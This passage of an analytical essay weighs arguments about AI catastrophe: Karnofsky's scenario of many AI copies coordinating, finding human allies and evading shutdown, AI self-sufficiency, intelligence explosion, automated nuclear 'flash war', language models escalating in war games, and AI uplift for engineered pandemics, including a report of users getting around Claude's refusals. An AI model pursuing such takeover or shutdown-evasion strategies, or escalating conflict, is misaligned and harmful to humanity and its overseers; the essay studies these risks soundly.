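copy-years of work. With cost projections that Ajeya Cotra had published, Karnofsky gets several hundred million copies running for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

These projections may be far off, since they are for a system that he assumed would arrive around 2036. If running a copy costs a hundred times more than he assumed, there would be only several million copies. That is still a large workforce for any one company to supervise, but his argument depends on the copies being about as numerous as humans.

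In this essay, Karnofsky assumes, without arguing for it, that the copies would turn on people, and asks who would win. People could try to switch off the servers, but he expects AI systems to be running much of the economy by then, and thinks they could find human allies and property where a large population of copies would be safe from shutdown. He also expects some warning signs. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance of success.

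The weakest assumption is that the copies would coordinate. Large groups of people seldom keep a conspiracy secret, and systems from rival companies would have to find one another and trust one another without anyone noticing. Copies of a single system may coordinate much more easily. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argues that they could share information at very high bandwidth and work together more coherently than any corporation. But they would also have the same flaws, so developers who caught one copy in a trap would know to suspect the rest.

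Since copies of an AI that act as one count as a superintelligence, Karnofsky's scenario doesn't strictly refute the rate argument, but it makes the argument much less reassuring. A superintelligence of this kind could arise because a company bought more computers, even if no single system became more capable. People waiting for a machine that outthinks the best scientists would therefore be looking for the wrong warning sign.

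### When the defenders are careless

An adversary needs less ability when the human response is less competent. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov (2026) complains that most takeover stories set a brilliant AI against a reasonably competent civilisation. He imagines AI systems slightly above human level working with human sympathisers on a dangerous virus. The research is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs. Nobody stops it, because the people who object are powerless and everyone else is busy, convinced that the concern is overblown, or involved in the work. His other examples include a ministry that orders a laboratory to switch off its safety filters, and companies that leave out a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 per cent.

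He supports this with real blunders. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of a training score, so it rewarded the sexually explicit text it was meant to discourage. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages. These cases show experts being careless when little was at stake. They are weaker evidence about what governments would do if an AI had visibly started to kill people, though with a virus, governments might have little time to make up for a slow response.

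One commenter on the essay doubts that such disasters would cause extinction. He argues that AI development depends on things like chip factories, laboratories and clean data, and that a bungled disaster would probably wreck some of these while many people were still alive. He describes an internet so full of scams, faulty code and hacking that people go back to paper and chip production mostly stops. That would be a global catastrophe, but it would also stop AI from getting more dangerous. *Slopworld 2035* is bleaker. In it, AI that is dumber than people destroys humanity because of hype, greed and overconfidence. Because it is a story, it can show how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

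### New means of harm

Bostrom and others infer from human history that greater intelligence brings enormous power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that the relatively small growth in brains that Bostrom credits with humanity's rise followed a much larger one. If that larger growth brought no comparable power, a gain in intelligence doesn't guarantee a similar gain in the ability to do harm.

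A second doubt, raised by a participant in a discussion under *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, is that even a superintelligence would have to learn by failing when it develops a radically new technology, and failures can attract attention. The participant argues that theoretical knowledge comes mostly from trying things and writing down what happened, and nobody has tried such a technology. Yudkowsky in effect answers this in his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, where he argues that a much more intelligent system could learn from much less evidence, up to the theoretical limit at which each yes-or-no observation eliminates half of the remaining possibilities.

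That limit allows for very fast learning. An ideal reasoner with a million equally likely hypotheses would need only about twenty such observations, since 2^20 is just over a million. But it would need to have included the right hypothesis among the million, and to find experiments that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses. Each experiment also takes as long as the chemistry or the cell culture requires. Superior intelligence would therefore reduce the number of experiments far more than the duration of each one.

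Catastrophe doesn't require wholly new technology, which may well take a superintelligence to invent. Nuclear weapons already exist, and so do viruses that have killed tens of millions of people. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that an AI with fast reactions, perfect memory and better strategic planning would already pose serious risks, without any science-fiction technology. Superhuman planning is a lot to assume, but an AI could have fast reactions and perfect memory without it.

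### Running the machinery without people

The third advantage is the ability to do without people. Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction by AI a global priority, base much of their case on AI's dependence on people for electricity, raw materials, chips and cables. They argue that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this dependence and protect humanity, much as a sensible person would protect the plants that produce oxygen. They also deny that the more intelligent species always wins. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them likely more intelligent than plants.

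The Devonian example works better against the rate argument than against Yudkowsky and Soares. It shows that a mass extinction needs no intelligent cause, but not that a large advantage in intelligence is harmless. Humans have driven other animals to extinction in far less time than the Devonian extinction took.

AI's dependence on people is an obstacle to takeover. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long that dependence will last. They define self-sufficient AI as systems that could maintain themselves and increase their numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening. His median estimate is fifty years.

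Much of the gap comes from the number of robots required. Cotra speaks of millions, while Lee thinks of 100 million or a billion. Lee's figure is higher because mines, forests and telephone lines all need workers on site, and because today's robots have clumsy hands and often break down. Suppose factories build 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they would have built about 10 million, enough for Cotra's estimate but not for Lee's. Reaching 100 million would take a little over thirteen years, and a billion almost seventeen. This calculation assumes that robots last and that a useful humanoid already exists, and Lee disputes both.

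He also raises the problem of unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies have every incentive to train AI on those skills, and that more capable systems will learn new tasks by trial and error.

Most of this route to independence doesn't require a superintelligence. Companies would automate mines and factories because it's profitable, and the AI in each robot would only need to do that robot's job. The exception is a shortcut Cotra also considers, in which superintelligent systems develop tiny self-replicating machines, partly biological, that make humanoid robots unnecessary.

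Some takeovers would not require full automation. An AI could depend on the people it ruled, as human rulers always have. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would tolerate this. If the arrangement were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even though billions of people survived. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

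Even to cause human extinction, an AI would not need working replacements for every human on the first day. It would need confidence that it could build them before its existing chips and fuel ran out, which makes Lee's estimate of decades important. Dependence on humans would restrain an AI only if it understood that dependence and tried to survive. A less intelligent system might destroy the people who maintain it by mistake, and in that respect it would be more dangerous than a superintelligence.

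Richards and colleagues expect people to intervene at checkpoints such as the construction of data centres and of autonomous weapons. But at each one, somebody has to give up a profit or a military advantage, and reaching a checkpoint doesn't force anyone to do so. The checkpoints are still valuable, since nobody can hide the construction of a hundred million robots. They give people far more notice than Yudkowsky and Soares allow for, unless a superintelligence arrives first and finds the shortcut.

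### How suddenly a superintelligence could arrive

Takeover by a superintelligence depends on the singularity hypothesis, which says that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are vastly more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then grow as fast as the hypothesis's advocates expect. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model of Bostrom's, it takes 17.9 months, because each doubling is quicker than the one before and growth becomes infinite after 18 months.

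Thorstad points out that fast growth often fades. In 1960, a well-known model extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity in 2026. The actual population this year is a little over eight billion. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen.

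Chips nevertheless kept improving at a steady rate, because companies spent far more on research. AI might supply the extra effort itself, and a simple model (not Thorstad's) shows what would follow. Let A be the ability of AI systems, let research effort grow in proportion to A, and let the percentage gain from a given effort shrink as A^b, where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is then

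g = k × A / A^b = k × A^(1−b),

with k a constant. If b is less than 1, growth accelerates and an intelligence explosion follows. If b equals 1, growth is exponential, and if b is greater than 1, it slows down. So the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule out an explosion; it matters how much harder they get. Thorstad's claim is that the burden of proof lies with those who predict one, and nobody has shown that b stays below 1 while intelligence grows a thousandfold. Research also needs computers and experiments, which an AI can't multiply by copying itself.

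The speed of the transition to superintelligence greatly affects how much warning people would have. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that events need not unfold "on a timescale that makes it easy for us to react". A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of the case from his institute, thinks takeover would be about three times less likely if near-human systems existed for three years before becoming obviously superintelligent, though this is a personal judgement rather than a calculation. Developers could use those years to study dangerous behaviour in systems they could still switch off. But companies would also be running enormous numbers of human-level systems during that time, as in Karnofsky's scenario, which needs no intelligence explosion.

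## Nuclear war and automated military decisions

Nuclear weapons are the clearest counterexample to the claim that a global catastrophe requires a superintelligence. Physicists and engineers built the first ones in 1945 without any AI, and a large nuclear exchange could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours. The adversary in a nuclear war is another government with ordinary human abilities, which are too little according to the rate argument's third premise.

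### Minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast may take only ten or fifteen. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, but officers still have to check the signal, reach the president and explain the options. The president might then have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch the country's own silo-based missiles before the attack destroys them.

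This haste is partly a choice, because submarines at sea are very hard to find and either country could wait for the first explosions and still retaliate. But both keep the option of launching on warning, so a false warning can be nearly as dangerous as a real one.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes.

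On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he didn't trust the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Soviet radars then detected no missiles, and investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the report, so it is an exaggeration to say he alone prevented a war.

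In 1979 a second source of evidence contradicted the first, and in 1983 it confirmed Petrov's judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites give a serious false alarm in one year out of ten, and that radars would wrongly confirm one such alarm in a hundred. The yearly chance of a confirmed false alarm is then

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. If leaders have to decide before the radars can report, it is one in ten. Software could compare satellites with radars at least as well as a tired officer. But software that merges all the sensors into a single assessment could also hide a disagreement between them, and nobody had programmed the Soviet system with Petrov's idea of how a war would start.

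Scott Adams counted nuclear war among the slow disasters that people saw coming and avoided. Governments have done much to avoid it since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But on any given day, the harm could still go from nothing to irreversible in half an hour, rather than building up gradually.

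The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have been able to attack each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent every year, they would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding war for that long. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been only 2 per cent. So the record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but it is hardly any evidence against 1 per cent.

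### How many people would die

Nuclear winter accounts for the largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war. Sunlight heats the soot from burning cities, and the soot rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. It then blocks sunlight for years, and crops fail in countries that no bomb has hit.

Lili Xia and colleagues modelled this chain in *Nature Food* in 2022 by feeding the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries. In their scenario of a war between the United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Global calorie production falls by about 90 per cent within three to four years, and more than 5 billion people have no food by the end of the second year. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people in the larger scenarios, although those countries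 have far fewer weapons.

The famine estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and they depend on how much soot is entered into the climate model, which researchers dispute. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires from a similar war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Critics answered that the simulated area had too little fuel to represent a dense city. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies reviewed the whole sequence from war to famine. They found large uncertainties about what would burn and how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and they did not estimate a death toll.

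The 360 million direct deaths would be a global catastrophe even without a nuclear winter. That is more than 4 per cent of the world's population, a share comparable to that killed by the 1918 influenza. A nuclear winter would make the catastrophe many times worse.

Even in Xia and colleagues' worst scenario, about a billion people survive, and researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that nuclear war would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Survivors might fail to rebuild, which would also be an existential catastrophe, but there is little evidence about how likely that is. Toby Ord guessed that nuclear war has about a one in a thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, the same chance he gave climate change. Nuclear war is therefore a way for AI to cause a *global* catastrophe without superintelligence, but it gives little reason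 to doubt that an existential catastrophe would require one.

### Flash war

AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how AI could make such a war more likely. In his scenario, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's arsenals, each hoping to deter the other from attacking. He tells two versions of this "flash war" story.

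With humans out of the loop, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and the enemy's allies as soon as it detects an attack. One day one of the systems malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. With humans in the loop, people watch the system's output, under public instructions to retaliate just as massively if they perceive an attack. One day the system misinforms one of the teams, and the war again kills everyone. ("Everyone" goes beyond what the studies of nuclear war support, though Critch's countries may also have fleets of autonomous weapons.)

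Critch tells both versions to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In his production web, a story about automated companies, competition keeps the process going. In the flash war, the process is countries deterring major threats by making major threats of their own.

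He accepts that one could call a flash war an accident, and that better detection systems would make it less likely. But he thinks the mutual threat of instant annihilation is just as much a cause as the malfunction. The war would not start that day without the malfunction, but the malfunction would only be a fault to repair if the threat did not exist.

The two causes call for different remedies, and some arithmetic helps to compare them. Suppose each of two systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a malfunction that starts a war. Over a century the chance of war is

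1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18 per cent.

If engineers make both systems ten times as reliable, the risk falls to about 2 per cent. This is a big improvement and requires no trust between the two governments. But nobody can confirm by experience that a system fails only once in ten thousand years. Simulated attacks help only if they resemble the situation that causes the failure, and nobody had planned a test for sunlight on high clouds.

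Mutual threat also gives governments a reason to remove people from the decision. Deterrence works better if the enemy is sure that retaliation will follow, and automation removes the risk that a person will lose their nerve. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

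Automation can also reduce the pressure to decide quickly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that would let officers in a bunker order retaliation if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch at the first warning.

The speed of missiles also limits how fast a nuclear war can unfold. If the enemy's missiles take thirty minutes to arrive, a computer that decides in a second gains little over a president who takes five minutes. Cyberattacks are more likely to set off a rapid exchange, because their pace depends more on the speed of decisions than on the speed of the weapon. But if automated cyberattacks reached nuclear warning systems, the country under attack might take them for preparations for a first strike.

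### Would the AI see it coming?

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, objected in a comment on Critch's post that such stories need a severe failure of alignment. He argued that the great powers have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons, and that an AI adviser that was honest with its government would warn of the danger. He conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

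In a comment, Jesse Clifton, who has also written a research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, then proposed a flash war with neither badly misaligned AI nor leaders who knowingly gamble. In his version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI because they believe it is extremely good at them. The systems are mostly aligned but not competent at this task. They make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, and persuade their leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders decide that the AI is still their best hope. Each side's AI remains unsure how determined the other side is, and they fight on until humanity is extinct or unable to recover.

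Shulman finds it implausible that leaders would need to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, or that they would choose to. If AI is powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without direction from human leaders, he expects it to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of war. The leaders might still end up in a war, but it shouldn't surprise them.

Clifton replied that leaders might see a system outperform people in many other fields and assume that it would do so in war. Competition could rush them into using it before anyone had tested it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. He also distinguished delegation that is impossible to reverse from delegation that leaders could reverse but may be afraid to, because taking back control in the middle of a fast war might make them lose the war.

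Shulman has the stronger argument about complete delegation. A country with submarines at sea doesn't need to give a machine the authority to launch, and its leaders have strong personal reasons not to. The point about forecasting is less convincing, because leaders can know a risk and still accept it. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even, and he went ahead with the naval blockade.

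Even perfect forecasts might not help. Suppose honest advisers in both capitals calculate that war is 1 per cent likely each year if both sides keep a hair trigger and 0.2 per cent likely if both give it up, but that a side that gives it up alone invites an attack. Neither leader will want to go first. Shulman thinks the powers could strike a bargain because they are so few and face annihilation, and good advisers might help. Each side would still need a way to check that the other had complied.

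His objection also gets weaker as the AI gets less capable. A superintelligent adviser might well predict the disaster and persuade everyone to avoid it. Clifton's scenario is most plausible when a system is impressive enough for a general to trust it but too poor at strategy to justify that trust, so a superintelligence would make the scenario less likely.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have begun to test how current language models handle nuclear crises. Payne had three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of thirty actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing its opponent's choice for that turn. The action didn't have to match the announcement.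 Occasionally the game replaced a model's action with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used tactical ones in every game with a deadline.

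All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something short of it, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident escalated that choice to all-out war. This fits Critch's point about malfunctions, since the same accident would have done much less harm if the model had not already escalated so far.

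Still, the game had a winner and a loser, so it poorly imitates a war that both sides lose. The models also had no cities to protect. Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Twenty-one games are also too few to distinguish a 7 per cent rate of all-out war from a 14 per cent rate, which here is the difference between one game and two.

A larger experiment found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the crisis scenarios, added sentences that stressed the danger or raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. They asked each version five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

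In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, and between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons. That share averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, since the models often cited a country's own doctrine.

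The most worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be the opposite. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often. The language a model reasons in may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

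The contrast with Payne's games is probably due largely to the format. His models faced an opponent over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice from a fixed list. The list did not include private messages or conditional offers, and when the researchers let models reject the listed options in a sample of the crisis scenarios, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. Neither experiment compared the models with human experts. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues did, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but their war game between the United States and China had no nuclear options.

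These results weaken Shulman's assumption that capable AI will give sound warnings, at least for the models tested. Those models could discuss nuclear doctrine fluently and still change their advice when someone repeated the question. The results don't show what a military system with its own data, instructions and safeguards would recommend.

### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged, in varying terms, to keep the choice to launch a nuclear strike in human hands. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. The two exceptions are Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. Under a 2022 North Korean law, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically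 and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. Outsiders don't know whether North Korea has any machinery to carry this out.

If governments keep these commitments, they rule out Critch's first version of the flash war, but not the second, in which people make the decision but rely on a machine's account of what is happening. Jensen and colleagues point out that AI can also shape the assessments and options that reach a leader. A leader with ten minutes to decide has little time to question them. A promise to keep raw satellite and radar data separate from the AI's summary would preserve the check that worked in 1979. A promise not to launch on warning would give leaders hours instead of minutes. Other governments would struggle to verify either promise, because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from outside a command centre what its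 software does or what orders its officers have.

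## Engineered pandemics and cheaper means of destruction

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, largely because the material for a bomb is hard to produce. A weapon of similar power that a small group could make would be harder to control. Governments couldn't identify everyone who might use it, let alone sign a treaty with them, and threats of retaliation don't deter people who are willing to die. Some writers therefore think the main danger of AI is the power it gives people, whether or not any AI turns against humans. Their usual example is an engineered pandemic, in which someone deliberately makes or alters the pathogen.

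### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

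In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would want his colleagues to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade them without telling them what it was. Once the secret was out, even in what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments might have to ban glass and search people's homes, and many cities would still be destroyed. Physicists established only later that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

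The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, at some point it will become extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

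By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, so a repeat of the 1918 influenza would fall well short. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

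| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction is so easy that a few people with extreme motives are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing enormous damage | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
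| 0 | The technology has a hidden flaw, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Critch's flash war resembles type 2a, and the real history of greenhouse gases is a milder form of type 2b. No type requires a superintelligence. AI is most directly relevant to type 1, because it could make expert knowledge easy to obtain.

How easy a destructive technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

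### A few dangerous people among many

Suppose N people are able to cause a disaster, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With an invented value of one in a million for p, the yearly risk is as follows.

| People able to cause the disaster | Chance of at least one in a year |
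|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 per cent |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9 per cent |

The people in the last row are no more violent than those in the first. To keep the risk at 1 per cent as the number of people rises from 10,000 to a million, society would have to make each person a hundred times less likely to cause a disaster.

Real people aren't independent or identical. One attack might inspire imitators, or it might frighten governments into a crackdown that prevents the next. Someone who has trained for ten years as a virologist has colleagues and a career to lose, so p may be higher among newcomers than among the experts who have the ability today. The value of p also depends on several things, including the wish to cause a disaster, the competence to succeed and the luck not to get caught. AI could raise N and the competence of attackers, but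 it could also help the police and vaccine makers.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving down the table. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that people often claim small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, but that he has yet to see a data series showing it. He also worries that extreme and very unlikely cases lead to bad policy. This is a fair challenge, since Bostrom's general remedy involves constant surveillance of everyone, which would itself be dangerous.

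The record of biological attacks supports Hanson so far. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. But, as with nuclear war, decades without a disaster are weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1 per cent. The number of people able to cause a disaster could therefore grow while the record stayed flat.

### Power without a rogue AI

The researcher Michael Nielsen (2025) applies this reasoning to superintelligence in *ASI existential risk*. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. This is a more extreme version of Bostrom's idea, because a black ball could be expensive. In Nielsen's main scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent AI to help him start a pandemic, and the AI helps him.

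This scenario involves no takeover, and the AI has no goals of its own. Nielsen thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible because they are used to humans ultimately controlling technology, and that they then wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. In his view, the danger depends on how much destructive power the machines provide, whoever uses it. That power would exist even if the takeover scenario were disproved.

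Nielsen expects sceptics to answer that nobody wants to end the world. His counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. By Nielsen's count they killed dozens of people, and he attributes the limited toll to luck. Aum shows that some people do want to end the world, but also that money, laboratories and scientific staff weren't enough to do it. That is somewhat reassuring, unless AI can supply what the cult lacked.

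Nielsen uses fire to answer other people, who feel that immense destruction can't be cheap. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause many deaths. According to figures he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fire. Fire is also an example of successful defence, but people have had thousands of years to develop building codes and fire brigades.

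Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that safety will develop alongside new dangers, as it did when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. He accepts that this will work for most innovations in the short term. It fails if dangerous abilities arrive faster than institutions can adapt, so he and the defenders of the rate argument disagree mainly about speed.

Nielsen assumes that superintelligence already exists, so he shows only that it need not be an adversary for catastrophe to occur. He grants that the underlying danger is scientific ingenuity used for destruction. A less capable AI could add to that danger, though how much is an empirical question.

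### An AI that refuses to help

A hopeful reply to Nielsen is that a well-aligned AI could foresee which technologies are too dangerous and decline to develop them. People have sometimes done this. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life, and some biologists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. In 2024 a group of scientists explained the danger in the journal *Science*, and those who had been working towards mirror life publicly gave it up. A more capable AI should be able to see such dangers at least as early.

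The reply works only if nearly all capable AI systems put everyone else's safety above their user's wishes. Alignment in the usual sense, the degree to which a system does what its user or owner wants, is not enough, because a system perfectly aligned with a cultist would help the cultist. Nielsen doubts that nearly all systems can stay this restrained, since armed forces and others will want systems without such limits, and people can cheaply strip the safeguards from openly released models.

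Partial success would still greatly reduce the risk. If a million people each have access to a capable AI system and 99 per cent of those systems always refuse, N falls from a million to 10,000, and the yearly risk in the table falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. The real reduction would be smaller, because people with bad intentions would look for the systems that don't refuse.

An AI must also recognise a malicious request before it can refuse it. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* mentions that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Some of these users got around the restrictions after Claude refused, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian.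 Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for future pandemics, so an honest request and a malicious one can look the same.

Foresight doesn't guarantee restraint either. Szilard saw the danger of nuclear weapons earlier than almost anyone, but he urged the US government to act because he feared Germany would build them first. An AI loyal to one government might give the same advice.

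### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together simulated rebuilding a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off.

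Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

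This result surprised the experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict it. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group would succeed. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect on beginners in 2025, such as a tenfold increase.

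The trial can't settle what the models of 2026 do. METR (2026) notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was still running. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 give accurate advice more often. Better models might not have helped the beginners much if they had failed only because they were clumsy, but bad advice is a problem that developers are already fixing.

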